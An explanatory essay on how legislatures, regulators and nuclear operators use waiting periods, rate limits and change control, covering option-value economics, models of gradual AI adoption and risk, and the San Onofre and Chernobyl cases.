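# Rate limits and waiting periods in the governance of powerful technologies

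## What are rate limits and waiting periods, and what are they for?

Rate limits and waiting periods are rules that make an action slower than it has to be. Legislatures, nuclear operators, aviation authorities, stock exchanges and software companies all use them, usually for changes that are hard to undo or that could hurt many people at once. They are meant to leave time to scrutinize a change before it takes full effect.

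Technology tends to shorten the time between wanting a change and making it, but people often need just as long to notice that the change was a mistake. A company that once had to retrain a room of clerks to change its payroll process can now update its software in seconds. But if the update contains an error that shows up only in people's pay, nobody will see it until payday.

Suppose an organisation takes sixty days to notice a bad change. If its staff make one change a month, they will have made about two more by then, but if they make one a day, they will have made sixty more, some of which depend on the faulty one. The number of changes made before the fault is found is roughly the rate of change multiplied by the time to detection, so lowering either reduces the organisation's exposure.

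Five terms cover most of the rules that institutions use to slow a change:

- A *waiting period* is a fixed minimum time between a decision or notice and the moment the action may take effect. Several US states make a gun buyer wait before collecting the weapon.
- A *rate limit* is a cap on how much of something may change, or how much of it people may use, per unit of time. A bank lets a customer withdraw only so much cash a day.
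- *Multi-step approval* means that two or more separate decisions must all come out in favour before the action goes ahead. In many parliaments a bill needs three readings.
- *Staged rollout* means releasing a change to a small share of users or machines first, and widening it only if nothing goes wrong. A phone maker sends an update to one handset in a hundred and watches for crashes.
- *Change control* is a set procedure for proposing, classifying, reviewing, approving and recording changes to a critical system. A power-plant engineer who wants to fit a different model of valve files a request, and a colleague has to sign it.

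Rate limits and waiting periods overlap with other controls in practice. Change control often includes a waiting period, and a staged rollout is close to a rate limit with a condition attached. But multi-step approval doesn't guarantee any particular delay, since it can be finished in an afternoon if all the approvers are available.

### What a delay can do

A delay can serve five purposes, and each depends on something different happening in the meantime.

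A waiting period can let an impulse pass. In *Explaining Social Behavior* (2007), the political theorist Jon Elster observes that emotions "tend to have a short half-life", so any obstacle to acting immediately may prevent rash action. Public authorities rely on this when they make people wait before certain important decisions. Elster adds that people rarely impose such delays on themselves, perhaps because they lack the means. Delay alone is enough for this purpose, provided the decision was impulsive.

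A delay can also give people time to learn more before they act. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. People learn from waiting only if the information comes from something other than the action itself, such as a study already under way or the experience of a country that went first. If a fault shows up only when people use the technology, a staged rollout is a better tool than a delay.

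Unlike waiting for news, finding a fault requires a reviewer with access to the system, the skill to examine it and enough time to finish. The reviewer must also be able to stop or alter the change for the discovery to be useful.

People affected by a change may want to object, and to do so they need notice and somewhere to take their objection. The notice can be very short. Under Rule V of the US Senate, quoted in Shepsle (2016), a senator who moves to amend the chamber's rules must give one day's written notice specifying the exact rule and the purpose. Senators can suspend a rule without notice only by unanimous consent.

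Finally, a delay can give people time to build protective measures. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program often withhold the details, commonly for ninety days, so that its maker can write a fix. This delay is useful only if the maker works on the fix during that time.

A delay has no benefit if none of these five things happens during it. Suppose a company must wait sixty days before releasing a product, but no outsider may examine it, the public has heard nothing about it, no new evidence is due, and nobody is preparing for its effects. If the company was not acting on impulse either, the wait only postpones the same release, and users lose sixty days of whatever good the product would have done.

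### Delay in constitutional thought

Lawmakers worked on this problem long before engineers did. In a postscript to his letter to James Madison of 20 December 1787, Thomas Jefferson called the instability of American laws "an immense evil" and proposed that a full year pass between engrossing a bill (writing out its final text) and voting on it. Legislators would be unable to change a word during that year. If circumstances seemed to call for more speed, two thirds of both houses could pass the bill sooner. The proposal combines a waiting period with an emergency exception, a rule that lets someone skip or shorten the normal procedure when time is short. It also freezes the text, so that critics spend the year examining the same bill that will come to a vote.

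The US Constitution contains no such rule. In *The Constitutional Law of Congressional Procedure*, Adrian Vermeule notes that some state and foreign constitutions have milder versions, such as requirements for three readings and bans on introducing or enacting bills at the end of a session. He finds it puzzling that the federal constitution has none of these.

Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag, must approve the same text twice to amend a fundamental law, with a parliamentary election between the votes. On 20 May 2026, it voted to make abortion a constitutional right, in a package that also widened the state's powers to revoke citizenship and restrict criminal associations. According to the Riksdag's *Yes to constitutional amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association* (2026), the newly elected parliament approved the package again on 11 November, and the changes take effect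 on 1 January 2027. The votes were less than six months apart, so the length of the wait matters less here than the election, which gave opponents a chance to choose members who would vote no. The Riksdag's *Vilande grundlagsändringar* (2026), a notice on pending amendments, describes the procedure more broadly, as a protection for democracy that leaves time for reflection.

Swedish legislators have since decided that this protection is not enough, and on 4 November 2026 they used the two-vote procedure to make the procedure itself stricter. From 1 April 2027, the first vote will need the support of at least half of all members and the second at least two thirds, according to the Riksdag's *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende* (2026). Members of five parties cast 243 votes for the amendment in the 349-seat parliament, enough to meet the new two-thirds requirement. All 61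 Sweden Democrats present voted against it.

*The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments* lists time as one of several ingredients in the rules for amending constitutions, along with multiple approving bodies, qualified majorities and referendums. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed a procedure for the United States that uses all four: a re-elected president proposes an amendment, two thirds of the legislature approve it, and a simple majority of citizens then approves it at each of the next two presidential elections. The two popular votes would be four years apart, but Ekeli, in *How Difficult Should it be to Amend Constitutional Laws?*, still regards the procedure as a significant improvement on the existing American rule, which Ekeli considers extremely hard to use.

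The best-known theory behind these arrangements is Elster's account of precommitment, in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In precommitment, someone who expects to choose badly later removes some of those choices now. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. Elster reports in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that many writers have understood constitutions similarly, as devices a political community uses to guard against its own tendency to decide unwisely. Spinoza made this comparison in the seventeenth century, likening the sailors to judges whom a king has instructed to disregard even his own commands when they break established law.

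Elster later concluded that he had taken the analogy too seriously. A nation is not a single person, and the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip had objected that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only to bind others. *Constitutional Precommitment* (2009) discusses two further objections, from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, to comparing constitutional limits enforced by judges to Ulysses at the mast. First, Ulysses plainly knows better before the song than during it, but citizens who disagree about rights are not under a spell, and an earlier majority has no such advantage over a later one. Second, the sailors only carry out an instruction, while judges have to use their own judgement. Pelc (2026), in an essay also titled *Ulysses Unbound*, puts the problem as a question for graduate students: "how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust?"

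A delay avoids much of this trouble because nobody has to decide whether Ulysses's earlier or later judgment should prevail. The later decision stands if people still want the same thing when the wait ends. A fixed wait also leaves little to interpret, since an official only has to count the days. Delay is therefore a weak form of self-binding. It is easier to justify than a permanent prohibition but protects less, because people can still make the harmful choice if the temptation outlasts the wait. Seip's objection still applies, since a majority can impose a waiting period on its successors as easily as on itself.

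*Timing Rules and Legal Institutions* (Posner and Gersen, 2007) offers reasons why legislatures adopt delays. Posner and Gersen argue that restrictions on the timing of laws are everywhere, though legal scholars have paid them little attention. They say a law's timing can matter as much as its content, because it determines when the burdens and benefits fall and therefore who gains. They argue that timing rules do and should reduce agency problems, in which people who act on behalf of others serve themselves instead. For example, a legislator might slip a favour into a bill that colleagues have no time to read. They also say timing rules mitigate "deliberative pathologies", the ways in which group decision-making goes wrong.

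Other accounts are less concerned with good deliberation. *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking*, a 2004 model by Francesco Parisi and colleagues, treats a law as an investment that its makers cannot fully recover and whose benefits are uncertain. In Fagan and Khan's summary of the model, lawmakers hold back when the resources spent on legislating cannot be recovered, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the rule will be worth more later, and its immediate benefits are small. In *Political Paralysis and Timing Rules*, Fagan takes up Daniel Herz-Roiphe and David Singh Grewal's more tactical argument that legislators who would refuse a painful reform today may accept one that starts later. Delay can also help legislators keep control over officials. The Regulatory Review's *How Long is Too Long for Legislative Delegation?* (2020) credits Matt McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast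 with the insight that delay is built into the regulatory process deliberately, partly because legislators want it. A delay is therefore poor evidence that anyone is being protected, since lawmakers may have wanted either time for scrutiny or for the law's burdens to fall after they had left office.

### Faster oversight or slower change

The gap between how fast AI advances and how fast institutions respond has become a pressing concern. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that AI models could hardly write one working line of code four years earlier, and that they now write most of the software at the leading AI companies. Congress can take several years to act on a single issue. Amodei accepts that government is often slow for good reason, since its powers are serious and should not be used hastily. But he thinks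 the first policy responses are at least a year behind the technology.

Amodei has a stake here because Anthropic published a legislative proposal with the essay and promised substantial money to support it. The wider thesis that a faster society overwhelms democratic institutions also has less support than one might expect. Van Kersbergen's research proposal *SLOMODEMO* describes the work on social acceleration and democracy as informative but too theoretical and speculative to have inspired solid empirical research. Amodei's narrower comparison between the progress of AI and the pace of Congress can be checked with little more than dates.

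In *The Moral Check*, Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali (2026) call this gap by its established name, the "pacing problem". They connect it with the Collingridge dilemma, which Amodei also cites. The dilemma is that a technology's effects are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily, so quicker legislation is only part of an answer. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected serious dangers from AI but could not tell what form they would take or how to test for them. A law written then might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real risks, so the company favoured transparency rules, which would produce the evidence for more precise laws later.

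The essay describes two ways to narrow the gap. One is to speed up oversight. Amodei expects AI to produce many more candidate drugs, but a candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline in the United States or Europe. He wants regulators to decide now under what conditions they would accept AI simulations in place of some slow experiments, such as toxicity tests in several animal species, so that they can switch as soon as the simulations work.

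Amodei recommends slowing the release of powerful AI models by requiring tests. Developers would have to submit models above a certain threshold of computing power to qualified outside testers, who would look at four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block a release that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft.

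Such a test is a gate, not a waiting period. It has no minimum length, so a model that passes quickly can be released quickly. The delay depends on how fast the testers work, so spending on faster testing shortens it. Under the waiting periods that others proposed for AI in 2026, and that Amodei himself proposed later that year, developers would have to wait the full period even if the testers finished early.

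There is a limit, however, to how fast oversight can become. Reviewers can work in larger teams, and software can replace some of their experiments. But if a harm takes two years to appear and nobody knows how to predict it, adding staff will not reveal it in two months. Once reviewers cannot detect harms any sooner, the only way left to reduce the exposure is to lower the rate of change.

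## When is going slower worth the cost?

Slowing the rate of change makes people wait longer for the benefits of each change. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends mainly on what they learn in the meantime. Economists worked out the basic reasoning in the 1970s, when they were thinking about forests and wild land.

### The value of keeping a choice open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered the development of natural land. A developer who waits a year can still build, but nobody can restore a wilderness after building on it. Their result, as Hanemann (1985) summarises it in *Quasi-Option Value*, is that the case for postponing an irreversible development is stronger once the decision-maker recognises that information about its consequences may arrive later. Arrow and Fisher called the extra value of leaving the land alone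 "quasi-option value".

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar conclusion from the planning of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners often simplify such a problem by replacing each uncertain quantity with its average. Henry proved that this shortcut leads them to choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. According to the OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the argument works only if there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more.

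A numerical example shows how much depends on the learning. Suppose a technology will yield 10 a year for ten years if it is safe. It has a 5 percent chance of being harmful, in which case it yields nothing and causes a loss of 1,000 once people have adopted it. Adopting it now has an expected value of 45 (95 percent of 100, minus 5 percent of 1,000). A planner who considered only the expected value would adopt it now.

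The planner could also wait a year and adopt only if no harm has been found. Waiting gives up a year of benefits, worth 9.5 in expectation, and would avoid the whole expected harm of 50 if the year were certain to expose a harmful technology. Waiting is therefore better than adopting now only if a harmful technology has more than a 19 percent chance of being exposed during the year (9.5 divided by 50). If the chance is 50 percent, waiting is worth 60.5, compared with 45 for adopting now.

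Economists use "option value" for two different numbers, as Traeger (2014) explains in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. Quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that the planner waits, and in the example it is 25, half of the expected harm. In Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's investment theory, option value is the net gain from waiting, which is 15.5 after subtracting the lost year. The 25 therefore overstates the net benefit of delay.

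Whether waiting is worthwhile depends heavily on the size of the harm. If the harm is 100 instead of 1,000, waiting a year is never worthwhile, because even perfect information saves only 5 and the planner still loses 9.5 by waiting.

A second wait is also harder to justify than the first. Suppose the planner waits a year with a 50 percent chance of exposing any harm, and nothing turns up. The probability that the technology is harmful falls to about 2.6 percent. A second year can then save at most about 26 but still loses almost 10. It is worthwhile only if the chance of revealing the harm is at least 38 percent, twice the chance required for the first year.

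All of this assumes that the planner controls whether the harm happens. If a rival might adopt the technology and cause the same harm anyway, waiting is less valuable. If waiting has a 50 percent chance of revealing the harm, it is no longer worthwhile once the rival is more than 62 percent likely to cause it.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* contains evidence that the general result holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

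### Adopting a technology gradually

The planner in the example had to adopt the technology everywhere or nowhere. In practice there are many levels in between. Hanemann (1989) found in *Information and the concept of option value* that some of the standard conclusions need changing when partial development is possible.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study an economy that can switch from an old technology to a new one sector by sector. Output grows faster with the new technology, but there is some chance of a "disaster", in which the technology turns out to have many harmful uses. Every sector using the technology then suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become. Some sectors can go back to the old technology, but others cannot. Schools, for instance, might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear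 that the models harmed learning.

The planner in this model is indifferent to risk and learns only by watching, since each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely. If the technology suits every sector equally well, the planner should adopt it in a given sector when

*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *μλη* × [ *Q*ₒ / (*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − 1) *Q*ₙ / (*ρ* − *g*ₙ) ]

The left side is the extra output from switching now, where *Q*ₙ and *Q*ₒ are what the sector produces with the new and the old technology. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck with the new technology. The planner believes with probability *μ* that a disaster will come at some point, in which case it arrives at a yearly rate *λ*. The chance that the sector cannot switch back is *η*. A stuck sector loses the old technology's output and suffers damage of *δ* times its new output. The growth rates *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ and the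 discount rate *ρ* convert these permanent losses into present value.

The result depends on irreversibility, because *η* multiplies the entire right-hand side. If every sector could switch back, *η* would be zero and the planner should adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive. When sectors may be unable to switch back, those with little potential for damage should adopt first, and riskier ones should follow as *μ* falls. Optimal adoption is typically slow at first and speeds up once a disaster looks unlikely.

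To illustrate, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 percent chance of disaster, an average of twenty years before it arrives, an even chance that a sector gets stuck, and damages of one to five times the sector's output. The old technology grows by 2 percent a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about forty years if it grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost sixty if it grows by 3.8 percent.

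Surprisingly, a technology that grows faster should spread more slowly. Damage grows with capability, so faster growth means a bigger disaster. Faster growth also makes the distant future count for more, so losing a few early years matters less. The effect takes time to appear. With these numbers, the formula has the faster-growing technology entering its first sectors after about nine years and the slower one after about eighteen. After thirty years, though, the faster one should be in about 14 percent of sectors and the slower one in about 29 percent.

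The forty and sixty years are illustrative, not forecasts. In the illustration, the two technologies start out equally productive, so hurrying gains almost nothing at first, and the damage is at least as large as the output in every sector. Where damage is smaller than output, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth should lead to faster adoption, although a gradual path is still best. They also note that faster adoption can be optimal if regulation or something else can prevent misuse.

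Acemoglu and Lensman's case for government action depends less on the numbers. Firms that bear only part of the damage will adopt too early, and perhaps in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A uniform tax would slow firms down without changing the order in which they adopt. They therefore consider a "regulatory sandbox", a sector-by-sector waiting period in which low-damage sectors choose freely and the government bars the others from adopting until a set date. They prove that some version of it improves on leaving firms alone whenever firms ignore part of the damage in every sector, though regulators need to know roughly where the greatest damage would occur.

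### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

The planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Arrow and Fisher made the same assumption, which Hanemann calls "independent learning". The assumption is reasonable if researchers can study the danger without wide adoption, but many faults show up only in use. Gans finds in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that when regulators learn from real-world use, there is generally a case for faster adoption, because harms then surface sooner and people can react to them.

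People can learn from a technology's use without releasing it to everyone. In the earlier example, suppose waiting reveals nothing, but a year's trial with 1 percent of users has a 50 percent chance of exposing the harm. If the harm is proportional to use, the trial is worth about 60, compared with 45 for adopting the technology everywhere at once. But if even a small release could cause the entire loss of 1,000, the trial is worth less than 36. A staged rollout therefore suits a drug that injures one patient at a time much better than an engineered virus that could spread from one laboratory.

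Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine two ways of learning in one model. A firm learns by doing when it scales a technology up, and it learns by waiting when it holds the scale fixed and lets time pass. Learning by doing risks scaling up something dangerous that nobody can scale back down, while waiting delays the benefits. The two can also interact, for example when a side effect appears only after a technology has been in use for long enough.

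The technology in this model is either good or bad for society, and its effects grow with its scale. The firm chooses the scale in each period and can never reduce it. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks, either because other people bear some of the harm or because it captures an outsized share of the gains. The regulator can use taxes, prohibitions or any mix of the two, but doesn't know what the firm has learned or how willing it is to take risks.

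Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an "adaptive speed limit". In each period, the regulator caps the technology's scale at the level it would choose if it ran the firm with only public information. The firm may choose any scale up to the cap without paying a tax. The cap changes as the regulator learns, either from the passage of time or from what the firm's expansion reveals.

Theorem 1 shows that no rule gives the regulator a better worst-case guarantee than the adaptive cap, across everything the firm might know and every degree of risk-seeking the model allows. If the firm has no private information, the regulator can do no better than dictate the path, so no rule can guarantee more than that path is worth. The adaptive cap guarantees that much because a firm that likes risk more than the regulator does will stop short of the cap only if it has found a reason for caution that the regulator would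 also accept.

Theorem 2 also assumes that the technology can take only a finite number of levels. Under that assumption, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that provides this guarantee and that the regulator always has reason to follow. Any other rule with the same guarantee must impose the same cap, but may also pay the firm to move closer to it. Once the firm was under way, the regulator would do better by withdrawing those payments, so its promise to make them would not be credible.

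These theorems support a rate limit more than a fixed waiting period, because an adaptive cap can rise as soon as good news arrives. The cap is harder to administer, though, since the regulator has to measure the technology's scale, estimate its value and revise both estimates. The guarantee concerns the worst case, so another rule might do better on average. The model also has only one firm, so it leaves out the rival who made waiting pointless in the earlier example.

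Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their result to account for the time it takes to develop protective measures. In this version, a bad technology can become good as researchers and lawmakers find ways to reduce the harm, but this happens more slowly at larger scales. An adaptive cap is still the best rule, but the regulator now has a second reason to set it low. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should decide and how to enforce it. They also think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal.

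### The danger of standing still

So far, we have assumed that the only harm from waiting is missing out on the benefits. This understates the harm of delay if the world is already dangerous. For example, people waiting for a new vaccine are still exposed to the disease.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced a distinction between two kinds of technological risk in 2014, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) defines them for AI. *State hazard* is danger that builds up with time spent at a given level of technology. *Step hazard* is danger that comes with each advance to a new level, and it depends on how far the technology moves, not how fast.

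Suppose that the present level of technology carries a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe each month, and that moving to the next level carries a one-off risk of 4 percent. If the move takes twelve months, the state hazard adds up to 1.2 percent and the total is about 5.2 percent. If a regulator stretches the move to twenty-four months, the state hazard doubles to 2.4 percent while the step hazard is still 4 percent, so the total rises to about 6.4 percent. (Adding percentages slightly overstates the combined probability, but the error is small at these sizes.)

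Slowing down increases the total risk in this example because nobody uses the extra year to make the step safer. If safety researchers halve the step hazard in that time, the total falls to 4.4 percent, below the original 5.2 percent. The extra year reduces the total risk only if they cut the step hazard by more than 30 percent. Gan's calibrated model of AI development and Bostrom's 2026 work on the timing of superintelligence both depend on this comparison between the risk that safety work removes and the exposure that delay adds.

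Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply similar reasoning to the whole future of civilisation. They begin by assuming that all the danger is state hazard. Each level of technology then contributes its yearly hazard multiplied by the years spent there, so

total risk = the sum, over all levels, of hazard per year ÷ speed of progress

If the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology, doubling the speed through a range of levels halves the risk from that range. This holds even if the levels ahead are more dangerous than today's, provided civilisation will have to pass through them eventually. People living through the acceleration see only part of the total risk, so they may see the danger rise and conclude that accelerating was a mistake. A permanent halt is the worst choice under this assumption, because the risk continues indefinitely. A constant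 hazard of 0.1 percent a year leaves about a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand years and about one chance in 22,000 of surviving ten thousand.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that richer societies will give up more consumption for safety, so faster growth leads to safer policies sooner. In their illustration, the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today and the long-run chance of survival is about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

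At a state hazard of 0.1 percent a year, a sixty-day delay adds about one chance in 6,000 of catastrophe. If reviewers used that time to cut a 4 percent step hazard to even 3.9 percent, they would remove about six times as much risk as the delay added. At a state hazard of 1 percent a month, however, the same delay would add about 2 percentage points of risk, and reviewers would have to halve the step hazard to offset it.

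Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider "transition risk", which comes from developing technology rather than having it. Suppose the hazard per year is proportional to the speed of progress raised to some power. If the power is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard but halves the number of years, so the total hazard stays the same, as in the step-hazard example. Doubling the speed lowers the total by about 29 percent if the power is 0.5 and raises it by about 41 percent if the power is 1.5.

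The power could well exceed 1 when developers make changes faster than reviewers can check them. More changes then build on each fault before anyone finds it, and one team of inspectors may miss things when several risky projects run at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a good enough policy response can make acceleration safe even at powers above 1. But they assume that one safety measure can protect against several experiments at once, which is plausible for monitoring wastewater for new diseases but not for protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy for itself.

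If all the risk is transitional, a complete and permanent halt is always safest because nobody ever takes the dangerous later steps, whereas a temporary halt only postpones them. In the later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on the new version, goes too far in concluding that risk "is outrun" and that caution should not mean braking. If the safest speed is above zero, permanent stagnation is not the safest choice, but the present speed could still be above the safest one. *Strategy* itself quotes a passage acknowledging that faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation.

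The results also concern acceleration across all technology, whereas most waiting periods hold back one product or one company. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce risk more than changing the speed of research in general. In one of their examples, safety measures improve independently of the dangerous technology, and speeding up that technology alone makes certain a catastrophe that might otherwise have been avoided. They also assume that governments respond to danger with optimal policy, though they cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that actual policy is far from optimal.

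### The conditions under which delay pays

Each consideration can go into one comparison. Delay pays when

chance of harm × chance that the wait exposes or prevents it × chance that nobody else causes it anyway × size of the harm

is greater than

benefits lost + added danger from staying put.

The terms on the first line are multiplied together, so a delay achieves nothing if any of them is zero. For a delay to be worthwhile, the harm must also be hard to reverse. If people could stop using the technology at the first sign of trouble and undo the damage, they would learn more by trying it than by waiting.

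The expected loss from delay is larger when the technology would remove an existing danger. In the worked example, suppose that the technology, if safe, would also protect people from a 1 percent yearly risk of losing 1,000. The expected loss from a year's delay then rises from 9.5 to 19, so the chance that waiting reveals the harm must be 38 percent, up from 19 percent, for the delay to be worthwhile. If that chance is 50 percent, waiting is no longer worthwhile once a rival is more than 24 percent likely to cause the same harm.

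## How do nuclear plants and nuclear weapons slow down a change?

A serious reactor accident does great damage that is hard to reverse, so a delay that exposes a dangerous change could easily be worthwhile. But a reactor may run for sixty years, and its engineers replace worn parts, rewrite procedures and fit new instruments throughout. If a regulator had to approve each change, safety repairs would wait in the same queue as trivial changes. US regulators therefore let plant operators make most changes without prior approval and require it only for those that cross a threshold.

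### Sorting changes under 10 CFR 50.59

The threshold is in 10 CFR 50.59, a regulation of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors. Under the eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the operator's engineers compare each proposal with the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and analyses the accidents it has to withstand.

The engineers first screen the proposal by asking whether it affects a function the plant is designed to perform, the way staff perform or control that function, or an analysis showing that the plant can perform it. Repainting a corridor affects none of these, but fitting a slower valve in the emergency cooling system might affect all three.

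If the proposal does affect one of them, the engineers write an evaluation against eight criteria. The operator needs a licence amendment if the change would:

1. more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident in the safety analysis report;
2. more than minimally increase the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction;
3. more than minimally increase the consequences of such an accident;
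4. more than minimally increase the consequences of such a malfunction;
5. make a new type of accident possible;
6. make possible a malfunction with a new kind of result;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material; or
8. depart from the method of calculation behind the plant's safety case.

The operator also needs an amendment for any change to the technical specifications, the operating limits written into the licence.

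If no amendment is needed, the engineers record their reasons and make the change. The operator has to send the NRC a brief description of such changes at least every 24 months, so the regulator may learn of a change almost two years after it happened.

If an amendment is necessary, the operator can't make the change until the NRC approves it. The NRC publishes a notice of the request, members of the public may ask for a hearing, and NRC staff write a safety evaluation. Neither route has a fixed waiting period. Even a hearing may not delay the change, because the Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC put an amendment into effect before the hearing if it finds no significant hazard.

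The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee’s Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) reports that operators carried out about 475 screenings and five evaluations per reactor each year, or about 49,000 in total nationwide. The NRC could not have fully reviewed each of these proposals, so the system relies heavily on the operators' engineers to sort them correctly.

The NRC added the word "minimal" in a revision it completed in 1999. Its staff had proposed the year before that operators be allowed to make changes without prior approval if the increase in risk was minimal (NRC, 1999). The regulation doesn't give a number for "minimal", so engineers have had to use their judgement.

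### The San Onofre steam generators

The best-known dispute about this sorting concerns the steam generators at San Onofre, a plant on the California coast. A steam generator is a large heat exchanger. Hot radioactive water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils the clean water around them. If a tube fails, radioactive water leaks into the clean water.

Southern California Edison, the plant's operator, replaced the steam generators in Unit 2 in January 2010 and those in Unit 3 a year later. The company evaluated the replacement under 10 CFR 50.59 and concluded that it didn't need a licence amendment. This was ordinary practice. Between 1989 and 2014, 53 of the 65 US plants with steam generators replaced them under the same rule, while six replacements followed an amendment.

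On 31 January 2012, operators detected a leak in Unit 3 and shut the reactor down. The estimated dose to a member of the public was about one two-millionth of the annual limit (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015, *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*). But the company found significant wear in more than a hundred tubes, which had been rubbing against each other. Because of a design error, conditions inside the generators were harsher than the designers had calculated, and the flow of steam and water made the tubes vibrate. Unit 2, already offline for refuelling, had two tubes with similar wear.

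In October 2012, Edison proposed running Unit 2 at no more than 70 percent power for up to 150 days before its next inspection. On 13 May 2013, an NRC licensing board ruled that the agency's process for deciding on a restart amounted to a licence amendment. Edison announced on 7 June that it would close both reactors permanently, though its letter to the NRC gave no reason. The commissioners later vacated the board's ruling as moot.

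An NRC team reviewed Edison's evaluation of the replacement in 2009, at about the time installation began in Unit 2. The evaluation was one of 35 items the team sampled, and the team agreed that Edison needed no amendment. After the shutdown, NRC specialists read the same file and found poorly supported conclusions, as well as changes of method that Edison should have considered for screening but had not listed. The NRC Office of the Inspector General called the inspection a missed opportunity and found no assurance that the team had reached the right answer. A former deputy head of the NRC's regional office thought, in hindsight, that Edison should have asked for an amendment, and he believed the NRC would not have approved the design.

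Dapas and colleagues, who ran three of the NRC offices involved, considered the procedural problems "tangential" to the technical cause. They argued that 10 CFR 50.59 only determines when an operator must seek the NRC's review. With or without an amendment, Edison had to check that the design was adequate, and the NRC cited the company for failing to do so.

These two readings are compatible. Edison's paperwork did not make the tubes vibrate, but if Edison had applied for an amendment, NRC specialists would have seen the design before anyone installed it. It's uncertain whether they would have caught the error, because it was in the modelling of conditions inside the generators, and a reviewer who accepted the company's figures would have missed it too. The regional official gave his opinion with hindsight, after the tubes had failed.

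The NRC was also slow to review what operators sent it afterwards. Its project managers had 90 days to review each update to a plant's safety analysis report. The Inspector General's staff checked the latest 21 updates in two branches and found that managers had reviewed five on time and nine after more than a year. Only two of the reviews mentioned the changes made under 10 CFR 50.59. Two managers said these reviews had low priority.

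### The Chernobyl test

The American rule covers tests as well as physical changes, because operators can endanger a plant without altering any equipment. The most serious example is the test at Unit 4 of the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986.

Engineers at Chernobyl wanted to know whether a turbine still spinning after a power failure could run the cooling pumps until the diesel generators took over. The plant treated this as a test of electrical equipment, and its chief engineer approved the programme. *INSAG-7*, a 1992 report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, includes the findings of a Soviet commission, which thought the plant should have treated it as a test of the whole unit and sought the agreement of the reactor's designers, its scientific supervisor and the state regulator. But the rules at the time did not require managers to consult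 any of them.

The designers knew about a fault in this type of reactor that the operators were unaware of. In 1983, staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had found that inserting the control rods could briefly raise the reactor's power instead of lowering it. If the programme had gone to the designers, they might have objected to the test or insisted on safer conditions, though this is far from certain, since they had still not corrected the fault.

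The test also started late. Operators began to reduce the reactor's power early on 25 April, but that afternoon the grid controller in Kyiv asked them to keep supplying electricity, so they held the reactor at about half power for nine hours. The night shift took over at midnight with little time to prepare. Soon afterwards the power fell almost to zero, and the operators could raise it only to about 200 megawatts of heat, although the test programme specified 700 to 1,000. By then they had withdrawn so many control rods that the reactor was unstable.

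The Chernobyl operators went ahead with the test anyway. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the control rods began to move in, the power surged and the reactor exploded within seconds. No outside reviewer had a chance to examine the plan during the nine-hour delay. The delay only meant that a less prepared crew ran the test, and they departed from the programme without anyone outside the plant considering the new conditions.

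Poor change control was only part of the cause of the Chernobyl accident. *INSAG-7* gives more weight to the reactor's design than the same group's first report in 1986, which relied on Soviet accounts that mostly blamed the operators.

The NRC's 1989 study of what the Chernobyl accident meant for American plants examined how tests and other unusual operations are approved, which in the United States falls under 10 CFR 50.59. Under that rule, an American operator planning a similar test would have had to compare it with the plant's safety analysis. But the operator's own engineers make that comparison, so a team that thought of the test as purely electrical might still have decided that it didn't need a full evaluation.

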